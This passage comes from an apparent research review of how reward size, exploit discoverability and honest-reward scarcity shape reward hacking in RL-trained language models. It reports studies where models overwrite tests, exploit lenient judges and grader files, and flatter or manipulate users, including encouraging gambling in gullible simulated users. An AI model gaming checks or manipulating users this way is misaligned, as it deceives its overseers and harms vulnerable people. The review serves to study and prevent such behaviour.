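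Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive where the policy settles when GRPO also has a KL penalty. For a question with two possible answers, each with a fixed reward, and very large groups, the result depends on β, the starting probabilities and which answer earns more, but not on how much more it earns. With a starting exploit probability of p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, their formula gives an exploit rate of 99% whether the reward gap Δ is 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The exponential formula for an ordinary KL penalty gives 0.7%, 13% and 96% for the same gaps. Part of the difference comes from GRPO's version of the penalty, which in effect measures distance from the starting model differently. Vojnovic and Yun show that changing the penalty and dropping the division recovers the exponential formula.

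Real groups usually contain more than two levels of reward, and then the size of the exploit's reward matters again, up to a point. For example, in a group of 16 attempts at a coding problem, 12 might fail and earn 0, three might solve it and earn 1, and one might overwrite the tests. The table shows the advantages of the exploit and of each honest success as the exploit's reward increases.

| Exploit's reward | Exploit, with division | Honest success, with division | Exploit, without division | Honest success, without division |
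|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.98 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 1.18 | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.82 | 0.08 | 9.19 | 0.19 |

Making the exploit ten times as valuable roughly doubles its advantage under GRPO, from 1.73 to 3.82, and the advantage can't exceed √15, or about 3.87, in a group of 16. The larger effect is on the honest successes, whose advantage nearly vanishes. If the exploit earned more than 13, the group's average reward would exceed the 1 earned by a correct solution, and training would push the model away from correct solutions. So an exploit with a very large reward spreads partly because the model stops learning to do the task.

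When the model can't solve a problem, the group contains no honest successes. A single exploit among 15 failures then gets an advantage of 3.87 whether it earns a reward of 0.1 or 100. The more a sweep of exploit rewards under GRPO relies on such problems, the flatter its results will look.

The division can also magnify a trivial difference. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), which presents a method for shortening models' reasoning, describes a trial of GRPO with a length penalty. When every attempt in a group was correct, the rewards differed only by the small length penalties. GRPO magnified these differences, so the answers shrank very quickly and the model came to optimize for length instead of accuracy. GRPO was abandoned for that reason.

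Some variants leave out the division. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group average, and RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. With these methods, an exploit that earns ten times as much is reinforced much more strongly. The speed of learning still may not scale with the reward, because the optimizers that developers commonly use to update the weights also do some rescaling. A report that an exploit's reward did or didn't matter is hard to interpret without knowing which of these methods was used in training.

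### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Abstaining is a convenient test of the theory, even though it isn't an exploit, because researchers can set its reward to any value. The Reinforced Hesitation experiments varied the penalty for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". The experiments used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice medical questions. The prompt told the models to answer only if certain but did not mention the rewards.

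Each model's accuracy before training gives a rough payoff gap for abstaining. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it could not abstain, so answering everything would earn it −0.06 per question on average. Qwen got 67.5% right and would earn 0.35.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite: average gap | Granite abstains | Qwen: average gap | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.44 | 0% | −0.85 | 0% |
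| −0.25 | −0.19 | 7% | −0.60 | 6.5% |
| 0 | +0.06 | 78% | −0.35 | 16% |
| 0.3 | +0.36 | 100% | −0.05 | 41% |

Granite jumped from 7% to 78% just as its average gap turned positive. Jha and colleagues describe Granite as highly sensitive to the reward and attribute Qwen's milder response to better internal calibration, meaning its confidence better matches its chance of being right. Calibration may matter, but the same reward also created different incentives for the two models. For Qwen, always answering was still slightly better than always abstaining, even at 0.3.

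Qwen presumably abstained mostly on the questions it found hard. At a reward of 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it still answered and earned about 0.50 points per question, compared with 0.35 for answering everything. Because the payoff gap differs from question to question, the overall abstention rate would rise smoothly even if Qwen switched abruptly at each question's break-even point.

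The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The jump in Granite is far too large to be explained by chance.

On open-ended maths problems, the same training had no effect on abstention. Granite abstained on 0.03% of them before training and on none after training with a reward of −0.25. At the starting rate, about one problem in 400 would have an "I don't know" among its group of eight attempts. Jha and colleagues attribute the result to this lack of exploration, which is consistent with the growth equation, since p barely changes when it is this close to zero. But they report only one reward for this setting, and Granite's accuracy rose to 66%, which made answering the better choice on most problems anyway.

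They then taught Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it to reply "I don't know" to problems it had previously got wrong. They trained the fine-tuned model in twelve separate runs, each with a different reward for abstaining, which produced the most detailed curve of this kind. Here are six of the runs.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstains | Odds of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
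| −0.95 | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| −0.75 | 12.4% | 0.14 |
| −0.5 | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| −0.25 | 81.2% | 4.3 |
| 0 | 96.1% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 55 |

This S-curve fits the exponential formula surprisingly well. From −0.75 to 0, each increase of 0.25 in the reward for abstaining multiplies the odds of abstaining by between 5.4 and 5.7. At the five lowest rewards, the models got 26 to 35% of their attempted answers right, so the average break-even reward for abstaining was between −0.47 and −0.30. Abstention passed 50% at about −0.47, which is a sensible midpoint because it is at the low end of that range.

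The fit doesn't show that the KL formula produced the curve. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the formula shouldn't hold for it exactly, and a mix of easy and hard problems with different break-even points could produce a similar curve. It is safer to conclude that abstention rose with its reward over a wide range, but far from proportionally. Correct answers fell from 25% to under 1% across the sweep, so the models were abstaining on problems they could have solved.

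Neither the growth equation nor the KL formula explains why abstention stayed flat in one sweep. When Jha and colleagues used the same two-stage method on the medical questions, Granite abstained on 4%, 8%, 7% and 5% as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.1. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, Granite had abstained on 78% of the same kind of question at a reward of 0. On its own, this sweep would look like strong evidence that abstention doesn't depend on its reward.

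### When a penalty silences good answers

Granite's complete abstention at 0.3 looks like the puzzle model's collapse under Reinforced Hesitation's heaviest penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of how such collapses happen, called the collapse law. The theory uses the same scoring rule as Reinforced Hesitation, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer.

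Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and suppose that answering loses m points on average over the training questions. By the growth equation, the logit of answering falls at a rate of a(1 − a)m. Once a is small, a itself falls at a rate of about a²m, so it shrinks like 1/(mt), where t is training time. The average reward is −ma, or about −1/t. It therefore rises towards zero, which looks like improvement on the training curve, while the model answers fewer and fewer questions.

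A KL penalty may not prevent this, even though it favors staying close to the starting model, which answered nearly everything. The penalty's gradient with respect to the logit contains the same factor a(1 − a) as the reward's, so both gradients shrink as the model stops answering.

If every question had its own logit, this would do little lasting harm. Che and colleagues prove that the probability of answering each question would then converge to the value given by the KL formula, and that with a weak penalty the model would answer roughly the questions it should. But in a network, the same weights influence the decision to answer every question, so losses on hard questions also lower the probability of answering easy ones. By the time the model could gain reward by separating them, it hardly ever answers, so it has almost nothing left to learn from.

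They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. They restricted the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing so that they could read the exact probability of answering. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

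The control run is the most persuasive part. It removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median on the well-known questions stayed at 1.000. So the model had stopped answering questions it could answer because answering other questions reduced its reward. The runs used RLOO, so GRPO's division can't be the cause.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 100% between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The theory allows for such recoveries but predicts that they come late. A researcher who had stopped that run at step 5,000 would have recorded total abstention as its final response to the penalty. The experiment used two models from one family and a question mixture designed to meet the conditions for collapse, so it shows that the mechanism is real but not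 how often ordinary training triggers it.

By the same reasoning, an exploit that earns a high reward on some problems could spread to others where honest work earns more. The exploit's reward on a given problem may then be a poor predictor of how often the model uses it there.

Che and colleagues also show how GRPO can cancel the penalty a designer chose. When a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, where G is the group size. Neither value depends on the penalty λ, so training behaves as if λ were 1. Suppose λ is 4.5 and the model would be right 70% of the time. Answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. But GRPO gives right and wrong answers advantages of equal size, and more of the answers are right, so training encourages the model to answer.

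Once the model answers often enough that most groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and pushes the answer rate back down. On questions like this one, the answer rate should therefore settle at around 1/G. How often the model abstains would then depend on the group size, which developers choose for other reasons, rather than on the penalty.

The researchers tested this by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and groups of 64 and 256. Below the predicted answer rate, changing the penalty did not affect the direction or speed of learning at any setting, even though the training rewards were driving the behaviour throughout.

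### Experiments that vary an exploit's own reward

Researchers have rarely varied an exploit's reward over several values while keeping everything else fixed. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the most extensive set of runs on the timing of reward hacking, with 325 coding runs under 33 training recipes. The recipes differ in model size, the order of problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, none of which changes the exploit's reward.

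Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come closest to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Every accepted answer earns 1, so the average reward for one of these strings is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards cancels the size of a reward but not how often it arrives, so differences in acceptance rate can still have graded effects.

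Two of the judges can be compared directly because the researchers trained the same starting policies against both. The first judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the second accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the first judge in all three runs but the second in only one of three. In four further runs, the researchers made a judge reject one string, and the model found a different one each time. Similarly, the copies that Beigi and colleagues trained with patched tests shifted to the remaining loophole.

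Which string the model exploited first depended on each string's acceptance rate multiplied by how often the starting model produced it. The number of training steps before exploitation took off was roughly inversely proportional to this product, as the growth equation predicts for a rare exploit.

Reward mattered more later in training. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two strings in the starting model, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The more common string spread first in all four runs, even though its acceptance rate was lower (61% against 90% in one pair, and 69% against 86% in the other). By step 300, the string with the higher acceptance rate had replaced it in three runs. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing that string before its higher acceptance rate could make a difference. Once the common string fills most of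 a group, the group's average reward approaches that string's acceptance rate, and only a string with a higher acceptance rate has a positive advantage.

This is the best available support for the claim that rewards determine which behavior a run ends with, provided that the model keeps sampling the higher-reward output. However, it doesn't vary one exploit's reward while holding everything else fixed, since the strings differ in more than their acceptance rates. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report a compatible result for overwriting tests. When they penalized this hack using a simulated monitor that made random errors, performance after training was in line with the average reward for hacking. With a 90% accurate monitor, that average was 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

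Other evidence comes from developers tuning their rewards. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, and gives a bonus for choosing the right tools when the final judgement is also correct. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference to performance, but giving it even when the judgement was wrong led the model to search far too much. With the doubled bonus, the model still needed a correct judgement to earn anything, whereas the second change rewarded searching by itself. That looks like the difference between changing the size of a reward gap and changing its sign, although the developers measured performance in one case and searching in the other.

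*ExpThink* (2026) reports a more gradual response to reward, from training a small model to reason briefly. The developers set the reward for correct but long-winded answers to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0, such answers earned no more than wrong ones, and the model learned to write very short answers at the expense of accuracy. At 0.3, it recovered some accuracy. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 made the average answer over 50% longer and raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks. Length can change gradually with the reward because a model can always write a little more or a little less. Overwriting tests is all-or-nothing for each program, so a graded response there has to come from differences between problems, a penalty that keeps the policy from shifting fully to the exploit, or stopping the run before the exploit has finished spreading.

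## Do exploits spread more when they are easier to find or honest reward is scarce?

An exploit can dominate one training run and stay rare in another even though it earns the same reward in both. Developers might call the first task "more exploitable", which can mean that the exploit works on more of the problems, that it earns reward more reliably where it works, that the model finds it by chance more easily, or that honest reward is harder to earn, making the exploit better by comparison.

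Suppose a working program and a successful exploit each earn a reward of 1. An honest attempt succeeds with probability h, and the exploit succeeds with probability r on problems that have the loophole. On those problems, the exploit's expected payoff minus the honest attempt's is r − h. On problems without the loophole, this gap is −h, because the exploit earns nothing there. If a share s of the problems has the loophole and the model can't tell which ones, the average gap is sr − h.

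None of these formulas include how often the model tries the exploit before training, though the growth equation shows that this affects how soon the exploit spreads. Making the exploit more reliable or honest reward scarcer therefore changes the model's incentives, but making the exploit easier to find does not. As a result, two runs can have very different exploit rates for reasons unrelated to what the exploit earns.

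### A planted word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a set of cheap experiments in which the exploit is a single word. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, had the small model Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct write short texts under explicit rules. A text about exercise, for example, had to have exactly five sentences, no commas and at least 20 different words. A program turned these checks into a visible score. It also looked for a planted word, such as "silver", that the prompt never mentioned. The training reward was

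combined reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score,

where the hidden score is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 texts per step.

The weight w sets how much the exploit earns, so a test of incentives would vary it. Prime Intellect instead varied the word's natural frequency, the difficulty of the visible task, the way the checks combined, a rule that conflicted with the word, and the system prompt. They changed w only in the system prompt experiments, where they set it to zero as a control. The results therefore show how an exploit spreads at a given reward, but they can't show how its spread depends on the size of that reward.

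To vary the natural frequency, the company dropped the rules and asked for a story about an ancient forest, with a different planted word in each run.

| Planted word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
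| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More common words spread sooner. Prime Intellect estimates that above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling in frequency makes a word spread three to five steps sooner. The frequencies of the rarest words are less certain. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" probably turned up once, twice and three times in 640 stories. With so few occurrences, their true frequencies could easily be half or double the stated ones.

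The words also differ in how well they fit the story. A forest story can easily include a copper key, but a weekday calls for a different kind of plot. As "Tuesday" spread, "iron" became 20 percentage points more common, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. "Tuesday" may have spread slowly partly because the model had to change the rest of the story to fit it in.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to spread, but the results for these words don't support so broad a claim. A run of 100 steps produces 12,800 stories, so a word with a frequency of 0.16% should appear in about 20 of them even if the model learns nothing. An exploit that the model produces once in a million attempts would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in a run of that length.

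The company then went back to the explicit rules and changed the difficulty of the visible task.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the texts contain the word |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
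| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the visible score could not improve, whether it was stuck at the bottom or already at the top. Scarce honest reward can't explain this, because two of the three fastest cases had full honest reward from the first step. This exploit doesn't replace honest work, because a text can follow every rule and still contain "silver". The word therefore adds w to the reward however well the model does on everything else, so the payoff gap was about the same in all five cases.

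Prime Intellect's explanation is that the two rewards compete for a limited learning signal. Dividing by the spread of rewards, as GRPO does, would cause this competition. Suppose w is 0.2 and one text in a group of 16 contains the word. If the visible scores are all equal, that text gets an advantage of 3.87. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, its advantage averages about 1.1, because most of the spread comes from the visible task. If this explanation is right, the best protection is a task on which the model's answers vary in quality, rather than an easy one.

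The evidence for this is only suggestive. The two moderate tasks differ by 19 steps, about as much as the harder one differs from the impossible task. In another experiment, what seems to be the "average of all checks" set-up passed 50% at step 64 rather than step 58, so differences of a few steps mean little.

Two further experiments show how a rule against an exploit can fail. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the word spread more readily. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so adding "silver" to a text that had already broken the rule brought no further penalty. The ban mostly made the visible score harder to improve. In the other experiment, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals, and "silver" took off at step 41 instead of step 64. A 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller difference in the same direction (step 53 instead of step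 66). Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to write "silver". If so, the instruction made the exploit easier to find without changing its reward.

### Making honest reward scarcer

Overwriting a test usually replaces honest work, so the chance of solving the problem matters more. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems with GRPO. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also rewrite the test function, although no prompt suggested it.

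Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in all five runs of each model. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still made real checks, and the models' own programs failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models rewrote tests less often and mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they returned to rewriting tests, this time with ones that always passed, and this became their main behavior. After 200 steps, Phi exploited the tests on 99.9% of held-out problems and Llama on 78.9%.

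The retreat from rewriting in the middle looks like a response to reward, since a failed rewrite earned no more than a failed solution. Wu and Tang attribute the return of rewriting to the scarcity of honest reward. Copies of Phi and Llama trained without access to the tests solved only 15% and 7% of the held-out problems, respectively. At those success rates, an honest program that compiles earns an average of about 0.96 for Phi and 0.70 for Llama, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5.

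Wu and Tang tested the explanation by replacing the hard problems with easy ones. Phi then solved problems honestly throughout the run. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to rewriting the tests. But easier problems may change things besides honest reward, such as how often a model tries to tamper with tests.

The researchers' other test changed fewer things. Each training step used 256 attempts, and they capped the number of correct attempts that could contribute to the update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The exploit still earned 3.5. As the cap fell, the honest phase became shorter and exploitation rose sharply sooner in both models. Phi had stayed honest in the uncapped comparison, which used the easier problems, so the cap seems to have caused exploitation that would not otherwise have happened.

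Capping the number of correct solutions used in training is close to a test of relative payoff. If 80 of the 256 attempts solve their problem, a cap of 10 means that training uses only one in eight of them. This weakens the reinforcement of honest solutions about as much as cutting their advantage to an eighth would.

A cap isn't quite the same as a lower reward. The model can't improve its programming from the correct answers that training ignores, so it solves fewer problems later and earns less honest reward. The cap also discards data, and runs that discarded the same number of attempts at random would show whether it matters that the lost attempts were correct. Even so, the exploit and its reward stayed the same, and exploitation came sooner the less the model could learn from honest success, as the incentive explanation predicts.

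Wong and colleagues also found that easier problems reduce exploitation. They trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 problems, which it initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. A successful exploit earned the same reward as a correct program. Exploits came to outnumber correct answers in all ten unmonitored runs on the hardest set, but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, and about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made only minor changes, so the easier problems did more than delay the exploit.

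The simplest theory doesn't predict this. If the exploit always works, it earns about 2.4 more than an honest attempt on the hardest set and 1.5 more on the easiest, so it should eventually win on both. One possible reason it didn't is that the gap shrinks as the model improves, and disappears on problems the model always solves. Another is that reinforcing honest answers makes the exploit rarer, until the model hardly ever samples it. In either case, the outcome would depend on whether the model learns the task or the exploit first.

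An exploit that earns less than a correct answer can also be worthwhile if the model rarely answers correctly. In a medical environment built by Wong and colleagues, patients end their questions by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. Training with this reward made the model agree with wrong suggestions over 20 percentage points more often than training without the 0.5 reward. The researchers point out that agreeing with wrong suggestions is suboptimal because correct answers earn more, but the starting model got only about 25% of the training questions right. Agreeing with every patient earns 1 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75, which is far more than the model could earn with its own diagnoses.

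### Finding the exploit

Wu and Tang's models were rewriting tests from the first step, but many models never start. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the file containing the puzzle and a separate file containing the program that checked the answer. Training rewarded passing the check, while the researchers separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

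They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to exploit the loophole, although the reward for exploiting it was the same for all eight. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% (fewer than 200) that cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had not learned the exploit before, but with these examples their exploit rates peaked at 80 to 90% during training. Llama 3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same examples, and its exploit rate stayed near zero.

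For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they also repeated the reinforcement learning without the cheating examples. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and the model came to solve about 78% of the puzzles. The loophole and the reward were the same in both cases, so the difference between almost no exploitation and almost constant exploitation came from the small number of cheating examples the model had seen before reinforcement learning.

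Khalifa and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. More cheating examples made exploitation start sooner. In Llama-3.2-3B, the exploit rate reached about 80% with all three sets, so the share of cheating examples affected only the timing, as the growth equation predicts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the run with 5% levelled off at an exploit rate of about 19%, well below the other two, but the instruction-tuned version of that model had reached about 60% with no examples. Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions probably made honest work more rewarding as well as introducing the exploit, so these runs don't isolate the effect of making the exploit easier to find.

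EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes how hard it can be to get a model to learn exploits. The non-profit research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Even the slow increase in measured exploitation was partly spurious, because some checkers had too few tests and accepted honest programs with bugs.

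EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. So a model that can find exploits when asked may rarely try them otherwise, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries. EleutherAI suspects this is why models learned slowly in its earlier runs, but it hasn't tested the link directly.

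Qwen 3 models aren't generally resistant to exploits. All ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on hard problems used Qwen3-4B. Their prompt named the function that would run the tests, so a model could come across the exploit by writing a function with that name. Many of EleutherAI's exploits, by contrast, required the model to work out a flaw from hints in the problem description.

A model's exploit rate before training is also not enough to predict when exploitation will become common. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the reward. In their 325 runs, a model with a higher starting exploit rate sometimes reached onset later. Sampling more attempts per problem could make onset earlier, as expected for a rare exploit. If a model exploits once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing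 an exploit, compared with 6.2% for a group of 64.

Putting the easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves mostly hard problems for later, when correct answers are too rare to compete much with an exploit the model has already found. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems help, because Wong and colleagues changed which problems the model saw, not just their order.

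The SimHack simulator uses this kind of information to predict onset. It describes each problem by the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. It then repeatedly samples attempts and updates the probabilities, including the effect that an exploit on one problem has on the others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the median onset for eight ways of training the larger Qwen3-4B. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others. (Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs typically never reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, SimHack's error is about 13%.)

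They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training runs, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, though the exploit earned the same reward in both.

Models can also fail to discover the behaviour the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on text versions of small grid puzzles whose visible reward leaves out a safety requirement. The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward, before finding a safer one, and prompts encouraging exploration didn't fix this. The experiments didn't vary the rewards, but they suggest that early discoveries can have lasting effects.

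### Exploits that pay less or work only in some cases

Khalifa and colleagues also took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the contaminated fine-tuning and reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while a real solution still earned 1. All three reductions brought the exploit rate below 20%, and larger ones did so faster. The model kept improving at the puzzles.

The copy with clean fine-tuning data learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles, which earns 0.78 on average. An exploit that earns 0.75 every time is slightly worse than that, so even the smallest penalty was enough to favor honest work. The exploit faded, which agrees with the prediction that the sign of the payoff gap decides the outcome. The results don't show much of a curve, because exploit use ended in the same low range under all three penalties.

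An unreliable exploit should spread like one with a smaller reward, because failing some of the time also lowers its average reward. In the main example, Wong and colleagues' simulated monitor still suppressed exploitation when it was 70% or 90% accurate.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and the rest did not. The researchers reduced the share of these manipulable users to as little as 2%, and the model still learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

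It could do this because each conversation included background about the user. The descriptions of manipulable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. A model that can tell manipulable users from others faces a separate payoff gap in each group. If it couldn't, a tactic that works on only 2% of users would lose reward on average and should disappear during training.

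As the share of manipulable users fell, the exploit rate stayed high among them but necessarily became small across all users. A developer who measured only the overall rate might conclude that the problem had nearly gone away. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem when 2% of users were manipulable, because the trained model scored no differently from the original.

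The training method may have amplified the effect. Each round trained only on the sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings and the sixteenth with the lowest, so users who gave extreme ratings could have had a disproportionate influence. The closest later evidence is Lyu and colleagues' comparison of a permissive judge with a stricter one. That comparison can't separate the effect of the share of exploitable cases from the effect of the payoff, because a string that a judge accepts on more problems also earns more reward on average.

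### Harder tasks for finished models

Honest work can also become harder after training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The agents could take shortcuts, such as reading answers from files meant for the grader or inventing the results of a step. Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

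The exploit rate rose in all 13 models on the harder versions, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. This resembles the effect of scarce honest reward in training, but here the models received no reward and their weights never changed. They may have learned earlier to look for shortcuts when honest work stalls. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to cheat, and successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

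The benchmark compares two DeepSeek models that share a base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Each model had about 240 scored steps, so V3's rate represents only one or two exploits, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

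Thaman describes this comparison as observational, because the models differ in all of their later training. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning, but it also lacked the example answers that may have taught V3 to follow instructions. There is also no known difference in how much reward exploits earned during the two models' training. The comparison is evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning goes with more exploitation, but it doesn't show that models exploit more when exploits earn more reward.

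Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), which shows that the models could usually complete the tasks without exploits. But this hardening at test time only removed opportunities to cheat. It didn't retrain the models, so they would presumably cheat again in the original environment.

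Of the four meanings of "exploitable", ease of discovery has the strongest evidence, because removing a few cheating examples from Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data prevented exploitation even though the reward stayed the same. The evidence on scarce honest reward is also good, and Wu and Tang's cap comes closest to isolating it. Less is known about reliability, which researchers have mostly varied together with the average payoff, and the evidence that the share of exploitable problems matters comes largely from one 2024 simulation. Differences in exploit rate between training runs are therefore hard to interpret, because the best-supported cause, ease of discovery, can vary while the payoffs stay the same.

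## What does stronger optimization against a reward model show?

Training runs can also differ in how hard they optimize. One run may last longer than another, or let the model move further from its starting point, while a given output earns the same reward in both. Researchers have studied this kind of change more systematically than changes to the reward for an exploit, mostly using *reward models*, which learn to predict human or expert judgements and then supply the reward for training.

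Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate and will overrate some of them. If longer answers usually won, for example, it may give high scores to length itself. Such errors can matter a great deal even if they are rare among ordinary answers, because optimization favours high-scoring answers, which can be overrated rather than good. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from somebody who overestimated the item's value.

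The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n* selection, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. In reinforcement learning, researchers can count training steps, but a step changes the model more at a higher learning rate. They therefore often measure the KL distance from the starting model, which is the same quantity that a KL penalty penalizes. For best-of-n, this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

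### The rise and fall of true reward

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which the optimization never used.

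At first both scores rose. Later the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *over-optimization*. If d is the square root of the KL distance and the starting model's gold score is set to 0, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, without deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

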